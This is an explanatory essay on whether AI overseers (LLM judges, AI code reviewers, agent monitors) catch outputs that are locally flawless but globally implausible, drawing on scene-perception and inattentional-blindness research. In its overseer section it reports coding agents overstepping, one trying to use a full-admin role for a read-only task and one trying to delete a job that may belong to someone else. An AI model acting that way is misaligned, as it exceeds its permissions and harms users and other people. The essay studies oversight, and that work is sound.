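# Can AI overseers catch outputs that are locally flawless but globally implausible?

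## What makes an output locally flawless and globally implausible?

An overseer, or checker, is a person or AI system that examines another system's output and decides whether to accept it, reject it or raise an alarm. AI models increasingly do this job. They grade other models' answers, review their code, and monitor software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools) as they work. Often no person reviews an output after the AI overseer accepts it.

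An output is locally flawless and globally implausible when each part passes inspection on its own but the parts don't fit together. For example, an itinerary might list real hotels, correct prices and trains that run, yet put the traveller in a Lisbon hotel and at a dinner table in Oslo at nine on the same evening. Unlike a misspelt name or a wrong sum, this error isn't in any single entry, so an overseer that checks the itinerary entry by entry may well approve it.

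### Where AI overseers work, and why people delegate to them

Researchers call a large language model (LLM) that grades text an LLM judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the simplest arrangement as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output being evaluated, C is any accompanying material, such as a marking scheme, and ŷ is the verdict, which can be a score, a preference or a critique. People use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and often disagree with each other. Developers then use the verdicts to rank models, to filter machine-written training data and to supply the reward when they train new models. Training that relies on these verdicts therefore does little to remove kinds of fault that judges never penalise.

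In code review, the handover from human to AI reviewers is easy to measure. A programmer, or now a coding agent, submits a proposed change as a pull request, and a reviewer examines it before it joins the project. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the company's AI reviewer, Copilot, does more than one in five reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Administrators can also let Copilot's approval count towards the approvals a change needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though this option is off by default.

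Often the author is an AI system too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests that AI products both wrote and reviewed. These made up 8.8% of the AI-written pull requests the study could identify, and it treats the count as a lower bound. The quarterly figure rose from under a hundred at the start of 2025 to about 80,000 by the third quarter. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests in a sample of better-known projects received no review. AI systems alone reviewed 59% of the rest, and people alone reviewed 10%.

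Volume explains much of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that engineers later reverted stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it.

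Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*. They found that reviews started by AI agents, or involving several agents, often ended sooner than human-only reviews, with no gain in quality. They measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as an oversized change or a missing description, so the study doesn't show how many faults got through.

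Overseeing agents strains people differently because it can involve hundreds of small decisions a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless. But in a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An AI checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but one would expect a similar decline in anyone who clicks "approve" all day.

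Speed and volume limit human supervision, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds another limit, work that lies outside the reviewer's expertise. The research field that deals with these limits is called scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as overseeing systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". With such systems, a person who relies on an AI overseer has little chance of noticing what the overseer missed.

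### Local faults and global implausibility

A *local fault* is an error visible in one part of an output on its own. *Global implausibility* is a fault that appears only when someone compares the parts with one another, with the goal, or with how the world works. Both definitions depend on what counts as a part, so any experiment has to define that first. For example, a contradiction between two sentences is a global fault for a checker that reads one sentence at a time, but a local fault for a checker that reads a page at a time.

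Global implausibility takes four forms, and the checker needs different knowledge to catch each one. In the first, parts of the output contradict one another, as in the Lisbon and Oslo itinerary. Almost everything needed to expose the contradiction is on the page. The checker only has to compare two entries and remember that a person cannot be in both cities at once.

A part can also fail to fit the situation. An ice axe on the packing list for a week at the beach contradicts nothing else on the list, and it may be an excellent axe. To see the problem, a checker has to know what people do at beaches. (Psychologists who study vision have a name for the matching regularities in pictures, *scene grammar*: which objects belong in a kind of scene, and where in it.)

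An output can also be globally implausible because it defeats its own goal. Suppose a driver plans an eighty-kilometre round trip to save money at a filling station where petrol costs two cents a litre less. The price is correct and the route is the shortest, but the fuel for the trip costs far more than the driver saves. Nobody could find this fault without knowing that the trip was meant to save money.

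In the last form, the output leaves out something necessary. For example, a schedule for moving house might cover the van, the boxes, the helpers and the cleaning of the old flat, but omit collecting the keys to the new one. A checker has to compare the schedule with its own idea of what a complete one contains, because the fault isn't in any individual line.

Companies that run AI overseers describe the same kind of fault. At Anthropic, an agent told to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The role was real and would have provided the access, but it gave far more control than the request called for, and the AI checker stopped the agent. GitHub gives its AI reviewer the issues linked to a code change partly to catch code that "looks reasonable in isolation" but doesn't match what the project asked for.

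### Why checking the parts cannot suffice

Consider three statements about the order of events:

- A comes before B.
- B comes before C.
- C comes before A.

An output might include the claims that A came before B, B came before C, and C came before A. Each claim is possible alone, and any two are possible together. The first two give the order A, B, C; the last two give B, C, A; and the first and last give C, A, B. All three together are impossible, because the first two imply that A came before C, which contradicts the third. A checker that examines each claim alone, or even every pair, finds nothing wrong.

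A checker that compares more parts of an output at once can still miss a contradiction spread over a longer cycle. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015), a work on the mathematics of quantum physics, uses the *liar cycle*, a ring of statements in which each one asserts that the next is true, except the last, which asserts that the first is false. Any n − 1 of the n statements are consistent, but the full set is not. So a checker that only ever compares k statements at a time will miss the contradiction in a ring of k + 1, whatever k is. *Non-locality, contextuality and valuation algebras* (2019) gives a more familiar case, a map that nobody can colour with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ, even though it is easy to give different colours to the two regions at any single border.

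The argument only rules out checking parts *in isolation*. A checker that reads the first two statements and writes down "so A comes before C" can catch the third with a single comparison. To do this, it must draw the right inference and still have it available when it reaches the conflicting part. Whether AI overseers do this is an empirical question.

Comparing every combination of sentences is a poor way to check a text. A text of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and most of those comparisons are pointless. A checker needs some idea of the whole text to choose which ones to make. Even a complete set of comparisons would not reveal that the moving schedule leaves out the keys, because no two of its lines conflict.

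### Implausible is not the same as false, unusual or sabotaged

A report that gives a town's population as 41,200 when the true figure is 42,100 is false but plausible, and a checker can find the error only by looking the number up. An implausible output can also be true. A ticket that has a passenger leave Tokyo on Tuesday evening and land in Honolulu on Tuesday morning looks wrong, but the flight crosses the International Date Line. Implausibility is therefore a reason to query an output, and the right response is sometimes an explanation rather than a correction. It would be sensible for a checker to query the ticket, but an experimenter who counted it as faulty would be mistaken.

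Unusual outputs are rare but still make sense as a whole. Anchovies in a lamb roast, for example, surprise many cooks, but the dish works. A checker that flags everything uncommon will catch some implausible outputs but also reject a good deal of sound work, which is one reason to measure false alarms as carefully as misses.

Sabotage is defined by intent, so a sabotaged output can be entirely plausible. The saboteur may have worked to make it so, as an embezzling bookkeeper makes sure the books balance. An output can also be implausible without any sabotage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists harmful actions that came from what the company calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent is trying to help and oversteps. In one example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete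 it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Evidence about how well overseers catch deliberate attacks does not necessarily apply to cases like this one.

### How to score a checker

The *hit rate* is the share of faulty items that a checker flags, and the *miss rate* is the share it lets through. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags. A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a checker can get a perfect hit rate by flagging everything.

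Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics and psychology that deals with such decisions, combines the two rates in a measure called d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0; z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A checker that flags sound and faulty items at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many items it flags.

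Suppose two checkers each receive 100 faulty reports and 100 sound ones. Both flag 80 of the faulty reports, but one also flags 10 sound reports and the other flags 50.

| Checker | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 |
| Jumpy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |

The steady checker separates faulty reports from sound ones far better than the jumpy one, which reaches the same hit rate largely by flagging more reports. Anyone who compared only their hit rates would conclude that they were equally good.

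Many AI checkers give a graded suspicion score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these checkers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. *LxCIM* (2025) describes AUROC more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. If two faulty items score 9 and 6 and two sound ones score 7 and 2, the faulty item scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Unlike d′, AUROC does not assume that the scores follow bell curves. If they do, and the curves have equal spread, the steady checker's d′ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93 and the jumpy one's to about 0.72.

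An earlier version of Anthropic's agent checker shows why the distinction matters. It used a quick filter that blocked when in doubt, then took a slower second look at whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second look, misses rose to 17% and false alarms fell to 0.4%. The full system discriminated better despite missing more, with d′ working out at roughly 3.6, compared with 2.9 for the filter alone. These numbers are rough, since there were only 52 dangerous actions and the ordinary ones came from a separate sample of 10,000.

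The AI checker's 89% and the paid testers' 13.6% are only hit rates. Anthropic published no false alarm rate for either, so nobody can compute d′ from the study. False alarms matter even more in ordinary use, where real faults are rare and even a low false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones.

### A question that an experiment can answer

The testable question is whether checkers miss global faults more often than local faults that are equally serious and equally obvious.

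The local and global faults being compared have to be equally serious, because overseers often have instructions to ignore minor errors. A checker that passes a misplaced comma and blocks an unworkable plan has followed those instructions, so the two results don't show how it handles local and global faults in general.

Matching faults for obviousness is harder. A contradiction between pages 3 and 90 is difficult to find simply because the document is long, so it shouldn't be compared with a misspelling in a headline. Two faults are equally obvious if people agree just as quickly that something is wrong when someone points it out. By that standard, the missing keys are as obvious as a misspelt street name. How often people spot each fault unaided is a worse standard, because it would build their own blind spots into the comparison.

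The checker must also have the evidence it needs. You et al. note that the record of an agent's work can look complete while contradicting the actual state of the files, and a judge that receives only the record cannot detect this. Such misses come from missing information. The interesting misses are those where the checker had everything it needed, either in front of it or in its general knowledge, and still passed the output. If checkers miss global faults more often than local ones under those conditions, at the same false alarm rate, they have a specific weakness in judging an output as a whole. If the gap closes once the local and global faults are matched for difficulty, the checkers missed more global faults because those faults were harder.

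## How do people detect an object that does not belong in a scene?

In the 1970s, psychologists began putting objects into pictures of scenes where they didn't belong. They mainly wanted to know how people recognise things so quickly, but their experiments also show when people do and don't notice global implausibility. An experimenter can put an object in an ordinary scene where it doesn't belong and in another where it does, then compare how people respond.

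The experiments rely on knowledge that nearly everyone has, mostly without having tried to learn it. Shampoo stands near the shower, cars are bigger than dogs, and pans sit on stoves rather than above them. These regularities are called scene grammar, by analogy with language. Viewers notice a badly arranged kitchen much as speakers notice a badly formed sentence, even when they can't state the rule that was broken.

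### Five ways for an object to be wrong

In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) proposed that only five relations separate a coherent scene from a collection of unrelated objects. They illustrated each relation with a fire hydrant that violated it.

| Relation | What normally holds | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Objects rest on a surface | The hydrant floats in the air |
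| Interposition | A solid object hides what is behind it | The building behind the hydrant shows through it |
| Probability | Objects turn up in some kinds of scene and not in others | The hydrant is in a kitchen |
| Position | Objects that belong in a scene have usual places there | The hydrant is on top of a mailbox in a street |
| Size | Objects have familiar sizes relative to one another | The hydrant is larger than a building |

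Biederman and colleagues called violations of Support and Interposition syntactic, because a viewer can see that an object is floating without knowing what it is. They called violations of Probability, Position and Size semantic, because the viewer has to identify the object to notice them. Both terms come from linguistics, where "He smiled the baby" breaks a rule of syntax, whereas "the angry napkin" is grammatical but makes no sense. They acknowledged that the boundary is less clear than the terms suggest. Even Support depends on what the object is, since a balloon can float but a hydrant can't.

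In 2013, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe drew the line between semantic and syntactic violations differently. They defined a semantic violation as an object that does not fit the meaning of the scene, such as a printer on a kitchen stove. A syntactic violation is an object whose position does not fit the structure of the scene. It can be mild, like a toothbrush lying in the sink, or extreme, like a pot floating above the stove. The hydrant on the mailbox, a semantic violation in the 1982 scheme, is a mild syntactic violation in theirs.

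A printer resting on a stove is locally flawless but globally wrong. The printer is ordinary, the right size, and on a flat surface that can bear its weight. Someone who inspected the printer and the stove for defects would find none, and would see the problem only by considering what a stove is for and what happens to plastic on it. The floating pot is closer to a local fault, because the error would still be visible if someone cropped the picture to the pot and the few centimetres below it.

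Biederman and his co-authors invited proposals for a sixth relation and reported that several years of discussion had produced none they could accept. Their list may still be incomplete, because a classroom full of children at their desks, with the moon and stars outside the window, arguably satisfies all five relations but is still odd. The list covers objects in the wrong place better than it covers events that don't make sense.

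### Recognising an odd object in a glance

For their first experiment, Biederman and colleagues made 247 drawings by laying transparent sheets over 17 backgrounds, such as a farm, a street and a living room. Each sheet showed one of 42 objects. The object was in a normal place in 42 of the drawings and violated one, two or three of the relations in the other 205.

Ninety-six students saw all the drawings. On each trial, a student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and pressed a switch. A fixation point appeared for half a second, followed by the scene for 150 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move to a second spot. A pattern of random lines then replaced the scene, and a dot marked where an object had been. The student said "yes" if the named object had been at the dot and "no" if it hadn't. The right answer was "yes" half the time.

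Students missed the named object on 24.9% of trials when it was in a normal position and on 45.0% when it violated a relation. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell whether the named object had been at the dot, fell from 1.62 with no violations to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. Nobody asked them whether something was wrong, so d′ does not measure how well they could detect that.

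The drop was a problem for a popular theory of the time, which held that vision works from the bottom up. A viewer first separates the surfaces in a scene and works out their depth, then identifies the objects, and only then considers whether they make sense together. Computer programs had shown that the first step was possible without any knowledge of objects. One of them, by Adolfo Guzman, could assign the surfaces in a drawing of piled-up blocks to the right blocks. But if people saw scenes in the order the theory proposed, a mismatch in meaning could hardly interfere with recognising an object, since the viewer would compare the object with its surroundings only after identifying it.

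Semantic violations interfered at least as much as physical ones. Biederman and his colleagues corrected for the size of each object, its distance from the centre, how much nearby lines camouflaged it, and which objects appeared in each condition. The corrected d′ values for single violations were as follows.

| Relation violated | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.70 |
| Interposition | 1.77 |
| Probability | 1.42 |
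| Support | 1.24 |
| Position | 1.05 |
| Size | 0.61 |

Objects of the wrong size were the hardest to recognise, even though bigger objects are normally easier to see. Having a building show through an object made no difference to how well people recognised it. A hydrant on a mailbox was at least as hard to recognise as a hydrant in a kitchen. People can tell that a hydrant doesn't belong in a kitchen just from knowing which objects are present, but to tell that it doesn't belong on a mailbox, they need to know how the objects are arranged. They evidently take in some of that arrangement within a single glance.

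An odd object did not make the normal objects near it noticeably harder to recognise. In one drawing, an enormous sofa floats above a street and a hydrant stands in its usual place on the pavement. When the dot marked the hydrant, students recognised it about as well as they did in a street without a sofa, so the sofa had not confused them about the scene as a whole. Biederman and colleagues concluded that viewers had formed the right expectations for a street, and that these expectations either hindered recognition of the sofa or failed to help it.

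Biederman's earlier experiments had given a different result. When he cut scenes into six pieces and rearranged five of them, people found it harder to identify the object in the piece that stayed put. In the 1982 paper, he and his colleagues guessed that the results differed because a street with one misplaced object still looks like a street, while a picture with enough misplaced objects no longer looks like a scene. If they are right, a single global fault may be harder to catch than general disorder, because everything around it still looks as it should.

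### Judging whether an object is wrong

The second experiment showed nearly the same drawings for the same 150 milliseconds, but asked 48 people to judge whether a named object violated any of the five relations. Each person read the object's name and then saw a dot marking where it would appear. The named object was always there. After seeing the drawing, the person pressed one key for "normal" and another for "violation". The experimenters had explained the five relations with examples beforehand, and a computer gave feedback after every answer.

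People flagged 88% of the violations and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the normal objects. Biederman and colleagues gave these rates for all participants and all kinds of violation together, and they imply

d′ = z(0.88) − z(0.103) ≈ 1.17 − (−1.26) ≈ 2.4

This is an approximation, because the pooled rates combine people of different ability and violations of different difficulty. Interposition had a far higher miss rate than the other four violations. But 2.4 is a good score, well above any score in the first experiment.

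Each added violation generally made an object harder to identify in the recognition task, but added violations generally made people faster and more accurate in the judgement task, where they were looking for oddities.

It would be a mistake, though, to credit the whole improvement to the question. The two tasks differed in at least three other ways:

- **Location.** The dot came after the scene in the recognition task, so students had to spread their attention over the whole picture. In the judgement task it came first, and an object's size and distance from the centre no longer affected performance.
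- **Identity.** In the judgement task people knew what the object was before they saw it. They only had to decide whether it fitted.
- **Expectation.** Violations were common. Going by the number of drawings, roughly three in four scenes in the judgement task contained one, whereas most people who check things for a living see mainly sound items.

The d′ values also measure different abilities, so the differences between them are not meaningful. A student who fails to recognise the floating sofa may still see that something is floating.

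Neither experiment asked people to find an unmarked fault in a scene they had no reason to suspect. Finding such a fault is harder than judging a marked object, because people often fail to report something in plain view when their task directs their attention elsewhere, an effect called inattentional blindness. The 88% hit rate comes from people who were told where to look, what they would see there and what sort of fault to expect.

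### Did people see less, or guess differently?

In the recognition experiment, students read the name of the object before they saw the scene. A student who glimpsed a kitchen but couldn't make out the object at the dot could reasonably guess "yes" if the name was "frying pan" and "no" if it was "truck". Such guessing would produce more hits for objects that fit the scene even if people saw fitting and odd objects equally well.

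In *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, Hollingworth and Henderson (1998) argued that such guessing could explain the results. Computing d′ should remove the effect of guessing, but only if each hit rate is paired with the false alarm rate from the same condition. The 1982 analysis pooled false alarms for likely and unlikely objects, as Leroy, Faure and Spotorno (2020) explain in *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects*. To see how much that can matter, suppose that people distinguish present from absent objects equally well in both conditions but say "yes" more readily to names of objects that fit the scene.

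| Name of the object | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ with its own false alarm rate | d′ with the pooled rate of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the scene | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Does not fit | 0.55 | 0.11 | 1.35 | 1.04 |

Pooling creates a difference of about half a unit where none exists.

Biederman and his co-authors had anticipated a version of the objection. They considered a student who can't identify the object at the dot but notices that something there is floating or out of place, and therefore answers "no". This strategy would raise the miss rate for odd objects, but it would also lower the false alarm rate, because the student would say "no" more often even when the named object was absent. The false alarm rate was instead 2.7 percentage points higher when the object at the dot violated a relation. This answers the objection for guesses prompted by what was at the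 dot, but not for guesses prompted by the name, and there are signs of those in the 1982 data. When neither object was in the kitchen, students were more likely to report a frying pan than a truck, and Biederman and his colleagues accepted that this might be guesswork.

The objection is strongest for Probability, the only relation whose violation makes the object's name unlikely for the scene. A fire hydrant is likely on a street, so people guessing from the name should make the same guess whether the hydrant is on the pavement, in mid-air or on top of a mailbox. Yet objects that violated Support, Position or Size had lower d′ than those that violated Probability, so guessing from names seems a poor explanation for much of the original result.

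Hollingworth and Henderson tested the comparison between likely and unlikely objects. With a design like the original, they found the usual advantage for objects that fit the scene. This advantage disappeared when they controlled for response bias. It also disappeared when people had to choose between two objects after the scene, so that a general readiness to say "yes" could not help. In one version, with the name shown after the scene, people did better with the odd objects. In a follow-up, *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint*, they asked people to tell apart two examples of the same type of object, and again a fitting scene gave no advantage. They concluded that people identify objects without help from their knowledge of scenes, and that this knowledge affects only what they decide to answer.

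Later researchers tried instead to prevent guessing from helping. Some stopped naming the object in advance and asked people to say what they had seen. *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* describes an early experiment of this kind, in which people saw colour pictures for 80 milliseconds, each followed by a mask, and were asked to name the object or its background. They recognised objects that fit the background more accurately than objects that did not.

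Leroy and colleagues did more to limit the effect of guessing. Their participants saw a picture briefly, then named both the setting and the object in their own words. Someone who recognised a mountain and guessed at the animal could have said goat, sheep or eagle, and would probably have been wrong. The researchers also discarded trials in which a participant got one answer right and made a wrong guess for the other that fitted with it. Average accuracy was still 65% when the object belonged in the setting and 46% when it did not. When the object and the setting appeared side by side as separate pictures, the figures were 65% and 52%.

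That last result helps show when the effect arises. If a familiar setting helped people pick out an object's outline from its background, it shouldn't help when the object is in a different picture. Leroy and her co-authors concluded that the advantage arises when viewers match what they have seen with what they remember, and that they need less evidence to accept a match that fits the setting. This could also be called a bias, but it operates during recognition and not only when people choose an answer.

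The dispute about mechanism has not quite ended. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) still describes the early forced-choice results as hard to replicate. The free-naming results are better evidence that, after a short look, people identify objects that fit the scene more often than objects that don't. If viewers need less evidence to accept an object they expect, they may also be poor at noticing when it is missing. For example, students reported seeing a frying pan in a kitchen that didn't have one.

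### Do odd objects catch the eye?

People usually have more than 150 milliseconds to look at a scene, so researchers have also recorded where viewers look as they explore one. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. *The Changing Landscape* (Williams and Castelhano, 2019) notes that people therefore move their eyes about three times a second, pausing between movements to take in detail (these pauses are called fixations). Gaze duration, the time from when the eyes land on an object until they leave it, indicates how long the viewer initially takes to process it.

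In 1978 Geoffrey Loftus and Norman Mackworth showed people line drawings that included a farmyard with either a tractor or an octopus in it. Viewers looked at the octopus earlier and for longer than at the tractor, and their eyes jumped to it from further away. They seemed to sense that something was wrong before looking straight at it. If this held in general, a glance over a scene would be enough for a fault to draw a person's attention; otherwise, people would find the fault only when their eyes happened to land on it.

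Other laboratories got conflicting results for the next thirty years. Võ and Henderson (2009), in *Does gravity matter?*, tried to resolve the conflict with realistic computer-generated scenes. Each of their 20 scenes came in four versions. In the kitchen, for example, either a pot or a printer rested on the stove or floated above it. The printer also appeared in an office scene, where it belonged, so any difference between printers and pots would tend to cancel out. Twenty-four students looked at each scene for 15 seconds, expecting a memory test.

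The odd objects did not draw the eye from a distance. Students first looked at an object that fitted the scene after about 3.8 seconds on average and at one that didn't after 4.1 seconds, but the difference was not statistically reliable. By then they had made ten or eleven fixations. Whether an object floated made no reliable difference either. A second group of 24 students searched for named objects as fast as they could and were no quicker to find the odd ones.

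Once students' eyes reached an object, they looked at it longer if it was out of place. On the first visit, they looked at fitting objects for 586 milliseconds and at semantically odd ones for 798. They looked at objects on a surface for 577 milliseconds and at floating objects for 806. When an object floated, they looked at it no longer if it was also semantically odd, like a printer, than if it fit the scene, like a pot. Võ and Henderson suggested that floating objects are more surprising because people almost never see them, whereas most people have found something in the wrong room.

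Võ and Henderson also had reasonable explanations for the earlier disagreement. The 1978 drawings were sparse, so an octopus stood out against the empty paper. In some later studies that found an early effect, researchers had pasted odd objects into photographs, and one picture still contained the shadow of the object they had removed. The odd objects were also more conspicuous. A computer model that ranks regions by contrast, colour and edges placed them about third on average, compared with eighth or ninth in Võ and Henderson's scenes. Viewers may have been responding to bright edges and stray shadows rather than to the meaning of the object.

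*Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence that people look at odd objects earlier as mixed, and the evidence that they fixate on them more often and for longer as robust. In the paper's experiment, 20 people looked freely at photographs of 36 indoor scenes, and looked more at odd objects than at fitting ones.

One proposed reason people look longer at odd objects is that these objects carry more information. To test this, Pedziwiatr and colleagues asked other people to rate how meaningful small patches of the photographs were, showing the whole scene beside each patch for context. Raters judged patches with odd objects to be slightly less meaningful than patches with fitting ones. This favours the simpler explanation that people look longer because odd objects are harder to make sense of. The result isn't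 conclusive, because raters had to judge how "informative or recognizable" each patch was, and an object can be informative because it is hard to recognise.

These findings are compatible with the high hit rate in Biederman's 1982 study, where a dot marked where to attend and one glance was enough to judge the object there. Without a dot, about four seconds passed before Võ and Henderson's viewers looked at the out-of-place object. Nobody in the eye-movement experiments had to say that anything was wrong, so the long looks recorded there can't show how many viewers would have reported the printer.

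### What brain recordings add

Scalp electrodes can detect a response to an odd object even if the viewer says nothing. Researchers average the electrical signal over many trials and compare it between conditions. Studies of language had already identified two differences. A word that makes no sense in its sentence produces a more negative signal, called the N400, about 400 milliseconds after it appears. A grammatical error produces a more positive signal, called the P600, at about 600 milliseconds.

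Võ and Wolfe looked for the same responses to photographs. Semantic violations produced a negative shift during the N400 and the slightly earlier N300. Mild syntactic violations, in which an object was in a possible but wrong place, produced a late positive shift resembling the P600. Extreme violations, such as a beer bottle hovering in the air, affected the N300 but produced no P600. Võ and Wolfe concluded that different groups of neurons handle the semantics and the syntax of scenes, and that the brain treats an impossible placement differently from one the viewer can make sense of.

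The semantic result is well established. Leroy and colleagues write that studies have reliably found a larger N400 for odd objects, although it is unclear whether the N300 reflects a separate process. *Semantic object processing is modulated by prior scene context* notes that later effects, after about 600 milliseconds, vary with the task and that their exact nature is still unclear. A P600 for a misplaced object doesn't prove that people use the same processes for scenes as for sentences, since different processes can produce similar signals at the scalp.

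A more basic limitation is that these recordings show only that people's brains respond differently, on average, to scenes with a violation. They don't show that a viewer noticed any particular violation or would have acted on it. A checker whose brain responds to the printer but who approves the picture has missed the fault.

### A standard set of pictures

Much of the disagreement about eye movements came from differences between the pictures. SCEGRAM, a collection of photographs of 62 indoor scenes, is meant to remove that source of confusion. Each scene has six versions. An object that fits the scene appears in its usual place, in a possible but wrong place, and hovering in the air, and an object that doesn't fit appears in the same three places. In a bathroom, the fitting object is a roll of toilet paper, the odd one is a cup, and the wrong place for both is the lid of the toilet.

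The cup is also the fitting object in a kitchen scene, where the toilet paper is the odd one, so nobody can identify the faulty pictures just by looking for cups. The photographers roughly matched the paired objects for shape, colour and size. They made objects hover by hanging them from transparent cord, which reduced the digital retouching needed. They also photographed every version without the object. The collection has 744 photographs of scenes and 62 of the objects alone. Pedziwiatr and colleagues took their 36 scenes from it.

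Twelve students rated how well each object fitted its scene, and their ratings suggest that violations are not always obvious. They rated all the violations as less consistent than the normal scenes, but they did not rate hovering objects as reliably worse than objects in the wrong place. One student reported imagining a hand holding the object up. Students also disagreed with each other more about the hovering objects than about the other violations. In a separate test of the photographs, viewers looked longer at semantic, mild syntactic and extreme syntactic violations alike.

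### The 1982 faults were meant to be obvious

Biederman and colleagues chose scenes with obvious violations. Two judges rated each violation from 1, not present, to 10, extremely obvious, and the researchers selected scenes with high ratings, which averaged 8.9. This made sense for a study of how quickly people take in a scene, since violations that viewers might reasonably dispute would have made the results harder to interpret. But it also means that the 88% hit rate applies to obvious violations, such as a hydrant in a kitchen or a sofa in the sky, and provides little evidence about how often people detect subtler ones, such as a bread knife in a bathroom cabinet.

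Violations that were equally obvious to the judges could still differ greatly in how often participants caught them at a glance. The judges gave Interposition and Probability the same average rating, 8.8, but participants missed Interposition violations far more often. The judges could study each drawing for as long as they liked, while participants had only 150 milliseconds. The 1982 experiments can't show how quickly detection falls off as violations become milder, because they included almost no mild ones.

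## Does the task given to a checker decide what it notices?

The people who judged the objects in Biederman's drawings had a task that directed their attention to the fault, but checkers often don't. For example, a checker asked to confirm the prices in an itinerary has no particular reason to look at the cities.

Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem, inattentional blindness, for half a century.

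### Counting passes and missing a gorilla

*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes a film that Ulric Neisser and his colleagues made in the 1970s. It showed two ball games, one superimposed on the other, and viewers pressed a key whenever a player on one team passed the ball. After about half a minute, a woman carrying an open umbrella walked across the screen. Only 6 of 28 viewers reported her. Viewers without a task always noticed her, so she was not hard to see.

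Some psychologists suspected that viewers of earlier videos had missed unexpected events because the figures were see-through. Simons and Chabris therefore made new videos, half with see-through figures and half with solid ones. Three players in white and three in black moved about, each team passing its own basketball. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit spent five seconds walking through the group. Viewers silently counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, kept separate counts of its bounce passes and its passes through the air. The combinations of video style, unexpected event, team and counting task gave 16 conditions, with 12 people in each.

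Of the 192 viewers, 46% missed the gorilla or the woman with an umbrella who walked across the screen. Viewers answered up to four questions, the first asking whether they had noticed anything unusual and the last asking whether they had seen that specific figure. Only one person who said no to the first question said yes to a later one. Viewers noticed the event more often when the figures in the video were solid, but a third of those who watched that version still missed it.

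The harder counting task reduced the share who noticed from 64% to 45%. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of the people following the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. Simons and Chabris suggest that people notice unexpected things that resemble what they are watching, though they accept that people may instead miss things that resemble what they are ignoring. Either way, the instruction affected which surprises people noticed and how often.

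Training doesn't remove the effect. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, which are small round growths. One scan contained a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists failed to report it, though many of them had looked straight at it. The gorilla was harmless to the patient, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults and colleagues, 2024) also reviews experiments in which radiologists missed findings that do matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

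### A gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, hid a picture of a gorilla in a dataset. They made up the body mass index and one day's step count for 1,786 people, so that plotting one against the other showed a gorilla waving. One group of students had to test three specific hypotheses, for instance that women who took more steps had a lower body mass index, and say whether they could conclude anything else. A second group had no hypotheses and only had to say what they concluded from the data. In the first group, 14 of 19 students missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of 14 in the second.

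This experiment comes close to testing whether people notice global implausibility. Each row describes a possible person, and a student can easily compute the averages and correlations. Only a plot of the whole dataset reveals that somebody made the data up. Students with hypotheses very often didn't plot the data, because their tests didn't require it.

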